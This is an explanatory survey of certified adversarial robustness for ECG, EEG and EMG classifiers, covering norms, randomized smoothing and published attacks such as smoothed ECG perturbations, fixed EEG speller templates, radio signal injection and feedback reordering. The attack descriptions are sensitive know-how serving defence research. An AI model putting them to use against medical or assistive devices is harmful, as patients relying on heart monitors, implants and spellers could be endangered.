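# Certified adversarial robustness for sensor and physiological signals

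## What a certified defence is, and why signals are a separate case

A machine-learning classifier has certified adversarial robustness if there is a proof that nobody can change its answer by altering its input within stated limits. A classifier is a program that has learned from examples to sort inputs into classes, such as normal heart rhythm and atrial fibrillation, or closed fist and open palm. Small, deliberate alterations to the input can make such programs err badly. Most research on this problem concerns photographs. The same methods apply to electrical recordings of the heart (ECG), brain (EEG) and muscles (EMG), and to other sensor data, but appropriate limits are much harder to define for these signals.

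Signal classifiers already have important medical and assistive uses. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists smart watches that warn of atrial fibrillation, spelling devices that let paralysed people write by EEG, and implants that detect an oncoming seizure and stimulate the brain to stop it. An attack on the seizure detector could drain the implant's battery or make the implant useless. An attack on the algorithm in an implanted defibrillator could cause needless shocks or withhold a shock the patient needs.

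### A recording as a list of numbers

A device measures the voltage at an electrode at regular intervals, and the number of measurements per second is the sampling rate. Each electrode or pair of electrodes supplies a channel. The Myo armband, a consumer device that records forearm muscle activity, has eight electrodes, takes 200 samples per second from each, and rounds every sample to one of 256 levels. *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks* (Xie, 2025) describes attacks on EMGNet, a gesture classifier that works on windows of 52 samples per channel, about a quarter of a second. Eight channels of 52 samples make 416 numbers, and d stands for this count from here on.

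Signal values have physical units, unlike the pixel values in a photograph. A pixel has a fixed scale from black to white, so a change of 3% of that scale means the same thing in every picture, but voltage has no fixed end points. Muscle signals at the skin reach about 10 millivolts from peak to trough, according to Xie, and EEG signals are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Programmers therefore normalise recordings before classifying them, often by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A change of 0.1 in normalised units is then 50 microvolts if the standard deviation was 0.5 millivolts, and 2 microvolts if it was 20 microvolts. A reader who doesn't know the divisor can't convert a published figure back into volts. The problem is worse if the program recomputes the divisor for each window, because an attacker who alters the window also alters the divisor.

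### Perturbations, norms and certificates

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that an attacker adds to an input x to make the model give a wrong output. An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute the gradient of its loss J (its error score) with respect to x, which shows whether slightly increasing each number in x would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method moves every number by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss, so δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ). Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and brings the result back within the permitted limits after each one.

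A threat model specifies those limits, what the attacker knows, and where they can alter the signal. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing and may only be able to send queries. Xie's threat model is fairly complete. The attacker stands one to three metres away, knows EMGNet's parameters, transmits at no more than 10 milliwatts, and keeps the perturbation within 1–10% of the muscle signal's amplitude.

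Researchers usually measure a perturbation by one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is the root of the summed squares, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, whatever its sign. They behave very differently on long recordings. If every one of d samples changes by the same amount a, the ℓ∞ norm is a, but the ℓ2 norm is √(d·a²) = a√d. For a change of 0.01 millivolts at every sample:

| Recording | Number of samples d | ℓ2 norm of the change |
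|---|---|---|
| Armband window, one channel | 52 | 0.07 mV |
| Armband window, eight channels | 416 | 0.20 mV |
| ECG, one channel, 30 s at 300 samples/s | 9,000 | 0.95 mV |
| ECG, twelve channels, 10 s at 500 samples/s | 60,000 | 2.4 mV |
| ECG, one channel, 24 h at 300 samples/s | 25,920,000 | 51 mV |

Doubling the sampling rate multiplies the ℓ2 norm of the same disturbance at the skin by about 1.4. For a signal of d samples, an ℓ2 limit of r guarantees protection against a change at every sample only up to r/√d per sample. *SoK*, a survey of certified defences (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), gives this conversion for images. On the 30-second ECG, an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 millivolts covers alterations as different as a steady change of about 5 microvolts and a spike of half a millivolt at one sample.

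A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set can change the model's output at a given input x. When a norm defines the set, the proof shows that F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, where F is the classifier. The largest r for which the proof holds is the certified radius. Li and colleagues state the same problem in terms of the margin, the gap between the model's score for the predicted class and its next highest score. If the smallest margin in the whole permitted region is positive, no attack within that region can succeed.

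An exact search is NP-complete for ordinary neural networks, meaning that no efficient general method is known, so most methods compute a cautious lower bound instead. A failed certificate may therefore mean that the input is vulnerable, or only that the bound was too loose.

A certified answer can still be wrong. For example, a program that labels every ECG normal has an unlimited certified radius but no medical value. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the certificate holds at a given radius. The model's accuracy under the worst permitted attack lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the strongest attack anyone has tried.

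### Why researchers wanted proofs

Most defences are empirical, which means that their designers have tested them against known attacks but have not proved that they work. In *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, Chowdhury and Hossain (2026) built a small neural network for EEG and compared it with three established networks on two datasets under gradient-based attacks. Their network classified the altered recordings better than the others did, but this result does not show how well it would perform against an attack designed specifically for it.

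In image research, tailored attacks have usually succeeded. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven of nine. A defence can make the gradient unusable without removing the adversarial examples. Standard attacks that rely on the gradient then fail, which makes the defence look strong, but an attacker can still succeed by substituting an approximate gradient.

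Designers responded by testing against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then broke thirteen more defences that had been tested this way. By 2025, later analysis had shown over thirty published, peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *AutoAdvExBench*. Breaking defences may also be getting easier. Tramèr and colleagues had insisted that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Five years later, Carlini and colleagues, including Tramèr, found that the best language-model agent they tried succeeded 21% of the time against defences in real research code.

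A certificate stops this cycle within its stated set, because no future attack that stays inside the radius can succeed. It guarantees nothing outside the radius, and the radii tend to be small. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the radii from smoothing for images as typically smaller than perturbations that people fail to notice. Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. The usual procedure runs the classifier 100,000 times for each input and allows a 0.1% chance of certifying wrongly, according to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024). *CPR* (2025), a study of ECG classifiers, also criticises smoothing for the computation it needs. It finds problems with the empirical alternatives too, noting that training on adversarial examples is computationally demanding and that filters that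 clean the input often fail against perturbations shaped like real heartbeats.

Three families of method produce certificates:

- Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes the majority vote, from which a 2019 theorem yields a radius.
- Bounded-sensitivity methods keep the network's Lipschitz constant small (the most its output can change per unit of change in the input), so that a wide margin cannot close within a known distance.
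- Formal verification works through the network's arithmetic, with a solver or with bounds on each layer, to prove that no input in the stated set reaches another class.

### Where an attacker can reach the signal

All three require choosing the set of perturbations first, and a sensible choice depends on where the attacker gets in. In *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) examine brain-computer interfaces from the brain and the recording device through wireless links to cloud servers and end applications, and find vulnerabilities at every stage.

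At the sensor, the weak point is the wiring. *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Differential Signaling* (2022) points out that sensors often put out only a few millivolts, compared with volts for digital signals, so it takes less power to disturb them. Leads and circuit boards act as accidental aerials, and the attacker transmits a radio wave whose amplitude follows a false signal m(t). Unlike an ideal amplifier, which only scales its input, a real one also adds a small term proportional to the input's square. Squaring the radio wave gives (1 + k·m(t))² · cos²(2πft), which has a slow component that contains m(t). Filters then remove the fast radio component and keep the slow one, which looks like part of the recording.

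Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023), in *Brain-Hack*, used this effect on a research-grade, an open-source and a consumer EEG device. Without access to the data stream, they forced a virtual keyboard to type characters of their choice, crashed a drone, and made a meditation trainer report false meditative states. Xie's attack on the armband cut gesture accuracy from 97.8% to 58.3% at one metre and one milliwatt. At three metres, accuracy was over 85%.

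Implants are harder to reach this way. *Ghost Talk* (Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues, 2013) studied interference with sensors of this kind, including those in implantable heart devices. A summary from USSLab, the research group of co-author Wenyuan Xu, reports that in open air, less than 10 watts could suppress pacing and trigger defibrillation shocks from one to two metres away, but that the range shrank to about 5 centimetres when the devices and leads were in a salt-water bath that imitates the body.

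An attacker can intercept the wireless link by placing a computer between the sensor and its receiver. Wu and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a Bluetooth interception tool captured data from a consumer EEG headset, changed them and sent them on. The last point of attack is the stored file, which anyone with write access to a hospital's or cloud provider's archive can alter at leisure before a classifier reads it.

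An attacker who edits a recorded file can make different perturbations from one who transmits by radio. Wu and colleagues name four practical obstacles to attacking live EEG: the attacker needs a separate perturbation for each recording, needs one for each channel, must see the whole recording before computing the perturbation, and must know exactly when the recording starts. These obstacles don't affect someone editing a file, but they seriously hinder a radio attacker, which is why Xie averaged the gradient over time to obtain steady tones that work whenever they arrive. A norm certificate covers every perturbation inside its radius, including many that no radio could deliver. For an attacker with the file, the certificate's size limit seems arbitrary, since nothing physical prevents that attacker from replacing the whole recording.

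### Why the image convention does not carry over

Image researchers justify a small perturbation limit by referring to what a human viewer would see. NIST describes the usual requirement as a perturbation so small that a person still recognises the picture correctly while the classifier errs. For photographs, a small norm is a tolerable proxy for a change nobody would notice.

Often nobody is watching a sensor or physiological signal closely enough to notice an attack. Heart monitoring in intensive care can last days or weeks, and Wu and colleagues consider labelling by hand impossible for wearable devices because they have so many users. A seizure implant reads the signal and acts on it by itself. When nobody is looking at the signal, an attacker has no reason to hide the perturbation. The Brain-Hack attack, as Xie describes it, drowned out the EEG, so a certificate with a small radius would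 not have helped. Xie's own attack used a small perturbation, largely because muscle signals are so much stronger than EEG that drowning them out would take 10,000 to 1,000,000 times the power.

When a person does look at the signal, what they notice depends on their training. Almost anyone can check the label on a photograph of a cat, but reading an ECG or EEG takes training that smartwatch owners seldom have, so they may miss changes that would alarm a cardiologist. Han and colleagues used two medical specialists as viewers for their ECG attack, a much stricter test than most wearers could provide. Even so, conventions from image research persist in work on signals. Xie's optimiser limits each change to 8/255, which Li and colleagues list among the standard radii for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. That is eight steps of brightness in an 8-bit picture, but the figure has no such meaning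 for EMGNet's input, which is a frequency analysis of muscle voltage.

A small delay, by contrast, is harmless but can be a large change by either norm. A crude heartbeat can be modelled as a flat line with a rectangular pulse 1 millivolt high and 0.1 seconds long, once a second. In 30 seconds at 300 samples per second, 900 of the 9,000 samples equal 1 millivolt, so the ℓ2 norm of the recording is √900 = 30 millivolts. If the whole recording shifts by 0.1 seconds, each pulse lands just beside its old position, 1,800 samples differ by 1 millivolt, and the ℓ2 distance from the original is √1,800, or about 42 millivolts. Erasing the heartbeat changes the recording by only 30 millivolts. An ℓ2 certificate wide enough to cover the harmless shift would therefore also require the classifier to give a flat line the same diagnosis.

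Even a one-sample delay, 3.3 milliseconds, changes 60 samples by 1 millivolt, the full height of the pulse. The ℓ∞ distance is therefore 1 millivolt, and the ℓ2 distance is 7.7 millivolts, about eight times the ℓ2 distance for the 0.01-millivolt change at every sample in the table. Real heartbeats have sloping sides, so a one-sample delay produces smaller distances, but after a shift of a tenth of a second the main spike still barely overlaps its original position.

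Some distances allow for shifts in time. Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two signals after stretching them in time to fit each other best, and *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) offers a DTW-based certificate for anomaly detection. But a delay can matter. Some EEG spellers depend on the P300, a rise in the signal about 300 milliseconds after a rare stimulus, so the timing carries information.

The ordinary norms can still be useful for signals. An engineer who knows that an amplifier can add an error of up to 0.01 millivolts to any sample has good reason to ask for an ℓ∞ certificate at that radius, whether or not anyone will look at the trace.

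## Altered heart and brain recordings from 2019: what counts as a small change

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, showed that changes of about 10 microvolts can make a neural network mistake a normal heart rhythm for atrial fibrillation, or the reverse. *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2020. A standard image attack left jagged marks that clinicians spotted easily, so the researchers smoothed the perturbation, which clinicians then often missed. Both perturbations stayed within the same ℓ∞ limit.

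### Smoothing the attack

The recordings came from a 2017 competition run by PhysioNet, a public archive of medical signals. The 8,528 single-channel ECGs lasted from 9 seconds to about a minute and were labelled as normal rhythm (5,076), atrial fibrillation (758), other rhythm (2,415) or noise (279). Han and colleagues trained a 13-layer convolutional network, which slides small filters along the signal, on 90% of the recordings and tested it on the rest. Its average accuracy on the three rhythm classes was 88%.

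The researchers who altered heart recordings in 2019 first tried projected gradient descent, with 20 steps of one unit each and a limit of 10 units on the change to any sample. *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) gives this limit as 10 microvolts. Each step moves every sample by the same amount, however small its gradient, so neighbouring samples can end up at opposite limits, and the trace shows small square waves that no heart produces.

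Similar jumps between pixels are hard to see in a photograph. *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2020) plotted the same two lists of numbers as grey strips and as curves. The difference between the lists was much more obvious in the curves.

Han and colleagues removed the square waves by averaging. Instead of adding a perturbation θ directly to the ECG, they replaced each value in θ with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, with weights that followed a bell curve. They did this with five window widths, from 5 to 19 samples (17 to 63 milliseconds), and took the mean of the results:

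x′ = x + ⅕ · (θ⊛K₁ + θ⊛K₂ + θ⊛K₃ + θ⊛K₄ + θ⊛K₅)

Here ⊛ is the averaging and each K is one set of weights. Another 40 steps of gradient descent then adjusted θ itself, so the search moved toward perturbations that still worked after averaging.

The weights in each window add up to 1, so averaging cannot produce a value larger than the largest in θ. The smooth perturbation therefore stays within the same 10-microvolt limit as the jagged one, and an ℓ∞ certificate with that radius would guarantee that neither changes the prediction.

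The smooth attack made the network misclassify 74% of the test ECGs it had originally classified correctly. For recordings of atrial fibrillation, the researchers aimed for a "normal" answer, because a missed diagnosis can raise the patient's risk of stroke and heart failure.

### What clinicians could tell apart

Two clinicians, a board-certified medicine specialist and a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, first judged whether each of 250 altered ECGs belonged to the same diagnostic class as its original. On average they said yes for 246.5 of them, so by their judgment the attack had changed the diagnosis in 1.4% of cases.

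They then tried to tell altered ECGs from originals in two sets of 100 pairs. They were right 95% of the time for the jagged attack and 62% of the time for the smooth one. Han and colleagues describe the smooth examples as indistinguishable from real ECGs, which is a bit too strong, because guessing would score 50% and the electrical specialist scored 65%. If that specialist judged all 100 pairs, the probability of scoring that high by guessing is less than one in 500. However, the clinicians knew that one trace in each pair was fake and could compare it with the original, which a doctor in a clinic could not do.

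Chen and colleagues tried to measure how visible a change to a line curve is. Their smoothness score is the variance of the differences between neighbouring values of the perturbation, var(δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁). They generated attacks that kept either this score or the ℓ2 norm small, and asked 57 people without medical training which altered trace looked closer to the original. Participants chose the smoothness version in 81% of the comparisons.

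The smoothness score is zero for a constant offset of any height, as Chen and colleagues note, and also for a straight ramp of any steepness. A threat model that limited attackers by this score alone would therefore permit unlimited drift. Chen and colleagues also considered a differentiable form of dynamic time warping, but each step of the attack took 12 seconds with it, compared with 0.05 seconds for the smoothness score.

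Chen and colleagues also showed 48 original and altered traces to three cardiologists, who gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original. The cardiologists read the rhythm mainly from the intervals between peaks, while most of the changes lay in the valleys. They noticed some subtle irregularities but thought these might be instrument noise, so they had no reason to suspect an attack.

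Three later studies tested whether experts can recognise synthetic ECGs, but did not attack a classifier. *PPGFlowECG* (2025) generated ECGs from optical pulse recordings. *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder* produced the standard twelve-channel ECG from three channels. *GenECG* made artificial images of ECG printouts from real recordings, and improved the images between rounds of testing.

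| Study | Viewers | What they had to tell from real ECGs | Correct (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 2 specialists | Jagged attack | 95% |
| Han and colleagues | 2 specialists | Smooth attack | 62% |
| *PPGFlowECG* | 5 cardiologists | ECGs generated from pulse recordings | Mostly near 50%; one scored 65% |
| *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder* | 3 cardiologists | Generated twelve-channel ECGs | 52%, 44%, 44% |
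| *GenECG* | Health professionals | Synthetic images of printouts | 63.9% in round 1, 53.3% in round 3 |

The *GenECG* images contain real heartbeats, so that test mostly measures how realistic the printouts look. The other results suggest that even cardiologists cannot reliably tell by eye whether an ECG is real.

But a cardiologist who reads the trace independently would catch most of these errors, even without detecting the tampering. In both attack studies, the experts' own diagnosis hardly ever changed, so it would differ from the fooled classifier's. This safeguard fails when nobody reads the trace, or when the reader accepts the computer's answer.

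### How common the adversarial examples are

Even one adversarial example limits the certified radius at a given input. Han and colleagues tested whether such examples are isolated. They took one altered ECG, added random noise with a standard deviation of 5 units, smoothed the perturbation again and cut it back to the 10-unit limit. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the network misclassified every result. The same procedure produced adversarial examples for 87.6% of the other test ECGs that they had attacked successfully.

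Plotted together, the 1,000 traces form a band around the original ECG. Where two of them crossed, the researchers joined the left part of one to the right part of the other, and the network misclassified these hybrids too. They also made another 1,000 traces by picking a random value within the band at every moment and smoothing the result. The network misclassified all of them.

Smoothing with Han and colleagues' window widths reduces the added noise from 5 units to about 1.5, so the first 1,000 traces all lie close to the adversarial example they started from. They show that a little extra noise usually won't restore the correct classification, but not that ordinary noise would push a clean ECG into the band.

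Han and colleagues concluded that training on adversarial examples protects only against the attack methods used to make them. They called certification with mathematical proofs "a more direct approach" and noted that other researchers had suggested it for aviation. They also recommended keeping a secure record of each ECG's path from the device to the analysis, so that a recipient could check that nobody had changed it. According to Medical Xpress's *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), the team acknowledged that a hacker would find it difficult to repeat the attack on a real device.

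### Fixed templates against EEG spellers

Han and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each recording, so they needed the recording first. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2020), Zhang, Wu and colleagues prepared perturbations in advance and used them to attack two types of EEG speller.

A P300 speller shows a grid of 36 characters and flashes its rows and columns in turn. The user looks at one character, and their brain produces a response called a P300 when that character's row or column flashes. After each flash, a classifier decides whether the recording contains a P300. With 15 repeats of every row and column, typing one character takes 31.5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues used 64-channel recordings from two volunteers, with 85 training characters and 100 test characters per volunteer. The classifier was a conventional statistical method that had won a 2015 competition, so the weakness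 also affects methods other than neural networks.

To make the template, they computed the gradient that would make each training example without a P300 look more like it had one. They scaled these gradients to equal length, added them up, filtered out frequencies above 15 Hz and kept the first 350 milliseconds. They then added this fixed template to the EEG whenever the row or column containing the attacker's chosen character flashed.

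The first volunteer's accuracy fell from 91% to 4%, and the speller typed the character the attacker chose 95% of the time. For the second volunteer, accuracy fell from 93% to 5%, and the attacker succeeded 91% of the time. Random noise of the same power had almost no effect.

During the altered periods, the template's amplitude was about 9% of the signal's for the first volunteer and 5% for the second. Zhang and colleagues had scaled the template to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 in each channel, measured in units of roughly that channel's standard deviation. Its norm over all 64 channels was therefore 0.5 × √64 = 4. The whole 0.6-second window that the classifier reads after each flash contains 9,216 numbers and has a norm of about 96. A certificate for one flash would need a radius greater than 4 to guarantee that this template can't change the classifier's decision.

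The other speller makes each of 40 characters flicker at its own frequency. The user's EEG picks up the frequency of the character they are looking at, and the program matches it to a character. Zhang and colleagues compared disturbances, each about 6% of the signal's amplitude, on the eight volunteers for whom the speller worked best. Random noise changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. A pure tone at one of the flicker frequencies reduced it from 80–90% to 48–84%. The specially designed templates made the speller type the attacker's character 75–100% of the time for six volunteers, 58% for the seventh and 17% for the eighth. An ℓ2 certificate has to guard against all of these disturbances equally, although their effects are very different.

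The fixed templates remove two of the obstacles to live attacks that Wu and colleagues list, because the attacker doesn't need a new perturbation for each recording or a view of the whole recording. Timing remains an obstacle for the P300 speller, where a template's effect drops quickly as the delay grows. The templates for the flicker speller still work fairly well when delayed, and they usually work on other people too.

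Zhang and colleagues judged the visibility of the changes themselves, from overlaid traces, averages and frequency plots, with no independent EEG readers. But a person using a speller also sees the wrong letters appear on the screen, and most users would stop using the device. People with advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which causes paralysis, may have no other way to tell anyone what is happening, and if they give up, doctors may conclude that they cannot communicate at all. In a test on recordings from eight ALS patients, a somewhat stronger template reduced accuracy to 10% or less for four of them, while another patient's accuracy stayed at 98%.

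EEG classifiers are still vulnerable in 2026. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested EEGNet, a compact neural network, on recordings of people imagining one of four movements. Changes of at most 0.005 in standardised units reduced its accuracy from 57% to 23%, slightly worse than guessing. A second network's accuracy fell from 58% to 42%. In an example from *RobustSeiz* (2026), changes limited to 0.05 raised the estimated probability of a seizure from 0.05 to 0.89 on a recording without one, and lowered it from 0.90 to 0.12 during a real seizure. The altered traces almost exactly overlapped the originals.

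### Changes that look like disease

Jia and Liao take the opposite view of the human observer, calling the cardiologist a "Human Firewall" who would dismiss the jitter from a conventional attack as a technical fault. They therefore allow much larger changes, but only if they look like something a heart could produce. Their criticism applies best to jagged perturbations, since Han and colleagues had already removed most of the visible jitter. In *CPR*, Jia and Liao describe smooth perturbations as imitating the shape of real heartbeats.

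The SCAR method finds a single perturbation to add to every patient's ECG. The perturbation stays below 15 Hz and within 0.1 millivolts on the limb channels and one chest channel, and within 0.2 millivolts on the other five chest channels. These voltage limits are 10 to 20 times the limit that Han and colleagues used. For a twelve-channel, 10-second recording at 500 samples per second, the perturbation's largest possible ℓ2 norm is about 37 millivolts, compared with 2.4 millivolts for a change of 10 microvolts in every sample.

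The perturbation fooled its target network 82% of the time, and two other types of network 58% and 31% of the time. Of the successful attacks, 90% produced a diagnosis of heart attack, although Jia and Liao had not set the program to target that diagnosis. The perturbation raised the ST segment, the stretch of the trace after the main spike, as many real heart attacks do. Jia and Liao report that cardiologists found such changes medically plausible, but they don't give the number of cardiologists or any scores, so their evidence about human readers is much weaker than that of Han and colleagues.

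A certificate with a radius large enough to cover these changes could also cover signs of real disease. An ℓ∞ certificate of 0.2 millivolts around a healthy ECG, for example, would guarantee that no rise in the ST segment up to that size could change the classifier's answer. Some real patients have such a rise, and a good classifier should detect it. If the forged trace is as convincing as Jia and Liao say, a certificate that covers it would also guarantee that the classifier misses a real heart attack.

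In Jia and Liao's experiments with defences, a network trained on conventional adversarial examples resisted SCAR about 90% of the time. However, a network that has learned to ignore a forged ST elevation may also ignore a real one. Jia and Liao prefer a version trained on both kinds of attack. Its overall accuracy is 71%, but that figure doesn't measure how many real heart attacks it misses.

Chen and colleagues point out that ECGs are distinctive enough to identify people, so a hospital could detect a swapped recording by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones. That comparison would help less against SCAR, which keeps the patient's own heartbeat and adds a new abnormality, as a real heart attack would. A secure record of where the file came from would help more.

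### Changing the order of events

*ConformalShift* (Vashagh and Vashagh, 2026) describes an attack on an ECG monitor that doesn't alter any waveform. It targets a safety layer that can flag more than one possible class for each heartbeat. The layer flags a class when 1 − p is no greater than a threshold, where p is the probability the classifier gives that class. With a threshold of 0.92, for example, it would flag a ventricular beat (an abnormal beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers) even if the classifier gave that class a probability of only 9%. On one standard dataset, the layer recovered 70–73% of the ventricular beats that the classifiers had missed.

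The thresholds adapt as doctors' diagnoses arrive. If a diagnosis shows that the monitor failed to flag a ventricular beat, the ventricular threshold rises by 0.072. If the monitor flagged the beat correctly, the threshold falls by 0.008. An attacker who can delay transmissions can therefore hold back a diagnosis that reveals a miss until after the target beat, so that the monitor evaluates that beat against a lower threshold. In one successful attack, the target beat had a score of 0.906. Reordering the earlier events lowered the threshold from 0.959 to 0.880, and the monitor no longer flagged the beat.

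The attack suppressed 4 of 6 eligible beats with one classifier and 6 of 10 with another, while random reorderings suppressed an average of 4% and 12%, respectively. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 30% to 90%. On a second dataset, the attack suppressed 5 of 15 beats with each classifier. Vashagh and Vashagh also assume an attacker who knows everything about the system.

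The attack changes no heartbeats, so the perturbation has size zero in any norm. A certificate of any radius for the classifier would remain valid throughout the attack, because the classifier's answers never change. Careful human observers wouldn't prevent the attack either, since all the doctors' diagnoses are genuine.

Treating the whole stream of heartbeats as one long signal would not help. Swapping a normal beat with a ventricular one changes many samples by large amounts, so the distance would rise from zero to far beyond a radius of a few microvolts. A more natural limit is the number of places an event can move. When Vashagh and Vashagh reduced this limit from 8 to 4 in the first test, successes fell from 4 of 6 to 1 of 6. A suitable certificate would prove that no reordering within the limit can push the threshold below the target's score. Vashagh and Vashagh suggest simpler protections,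 such as authenticated timestamps, rejection of old feedback and limits on sudden changes in the threshold.

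## Randomized smoothing: the 2019 theorem and its tests on signals

Randomized smoothing can give almost any classifier a certified ℓ2 radius because it only counts the classifier's answers on noisy copies of an input. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the radius formula that most later work uses. The formula applies to an ECG or EEG network as readily as to an image network. But on a ten-second ECG, a typical certificate covers only a few microvolts per sample. A 2024 test on six time-series datasets included no physiological recordings.

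### The theorem

Start with any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f would return most often if random noise ε altered the input x:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The last expression means that every sample of the recording receives its own independent random value, from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer, A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The theorem guarantees that g also answers A at x + δ for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

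R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. It maps 0.5 to 0, 0.84 to about 1, and 0.977 to about 2. Since p_B can't exceed 1 − p_A, a program that has only p_A can use 1 − p_A for p_B, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof is easiest with two classes. The noisy copies of x form a round cloud centred on x, and f classifies a share p_A of them as A. A perturbation δ moves the cloud but does not change the classifier, so the drop in A's share depends on where the points assigned to the other class lie. For a given p_A, the drop is largest when these points all lie on the side toward which the cloud moves, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ, because that is where probability rises most. Cohen and colleagues prove this with an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the best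 statistical test between two distributions.

Suppose a flat boundary has a share p_A of the Gaussian noise cloud on the same side as the cloud's centre, x. The boundary then lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Moving the cloud by ‖δ‖₂ straight towards the boundary reduces that share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). The share stays above one half, and class A keeps its majority, until the centre reaches the boundary. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.977, the boundary is two standard deviations from x, so the certified radius is 1.

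The formula gives the largest radius that can be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed version changes its prediction. Earlier proofs by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Bai Li and colleagues gave smaller radii for the same noise. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, but states that the worst-case approach still performs best.

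A particular network is usually less fragile than the worst case the certificate allows for. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed image classifier, they found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of certified inputs and within twice the radius for 53%.

By the theorem, the set that can be certified from only the votes under independent noise of equal strength is exactly an ℓ2 ball, so the certificate can't offer signals extra protection against slow drift or small delays.

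### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it by sampling:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Classify a larger number n of fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound p on the candidate's true probability, with a chance of at most α that the bound is too high. The usual α is 0.001.
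4. If p is greater than one half, return the candidate and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because choosing the winner and measuring its lead from the same votes would exaggerate the lead.

If all n votes agree, the lower bound on the winning class's probability is α^(1/n). This is the value of p at which the chance of n agreeing votes, pⁿ, equals α. The bound is below 1 for any finite n, however robust the classifier is, so even a program that gives every ECG the same answer gets a finite certificate.

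The allowed error α applies to each certificate separately. A monitor that certified consecutive ten-second windows all day would issue 8,640 certificates, and at α = 0.001 up to about nine of them could be wrong on average. A smaller α reduces the certified radius only slightly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of α.

Finding the smoothed classifier's answer without a radius can take far fewer copies. The program returns the leading class if its lead is statistically clear and abstains otherwise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' program abstained on 12% of inputs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise these rates with a perturbation slightly smaller than the radius, which may leave the correct class with just over half of the votes. The theorem still holds, but the program abstains because the lead is too small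 to be statistically clear. For a heart monitor, an abstention at the wrong moment could be as harmful as a wrong answer.

The base classifier also has to work on noisy recordings. The noise is much larger than the perturbations the certificate covers, and clean training recordings may contain nothing like it, so Cohen and colleagues add noise of the same strength during training. More noise makes large radii possible but lowers accuracy, a trade-off that *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026) also describes for gas sensors.

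### A ten-second ECG in microvolts

For example, a ten-second, single-channel ECG recorded at 300 samples per second has 3,000 samples. The program divides every voltage by a standard deviation of 0.2 millivolts, makes 1,000 copies of the signal, adds random noise with σ = 0.5 to each, and classifies them. All 1,000 copies receive the same label, and the allowed error is 0.001.

The lower bound is 0.001^(1/1000) = 0.9931. On the bell curve this corresponds to 2.46 standard deviations, so the radius is R = 0.5 × 2.46 = 1.23 in normalised units, or about 0.25 millivolts.

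The radius of 1.23 limits the norm of the whole perturbation. An attacker could use all of it on one sample and make a spike of just under 0.25 millivolts. If the attacker spreads it evenly over all 3,000 samples, each can change by 1.23/√3000 = 0.0225 units, or about 4.5 microvolts. A change of 10 microvolts (0.05 units) at every sample has a norm of 0.05 × √3000 = 2.74, more than twice the radius, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

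Han and colleagues limited the change at each sample to 10 microvolts. Smooth perturbations need not reach that limit at every sample, so the certificate would cover those with a root-mean-square size below 4.5 microvolts, but not the rest.

More votes help only slowly, even when all of them agree:

| Unanimous votes | Certified radius | Largest equal change at every sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 2.7 µV |
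| 1,000 | 1.23 | 4.5 µV |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 5.8 µV |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 7.0 µV |
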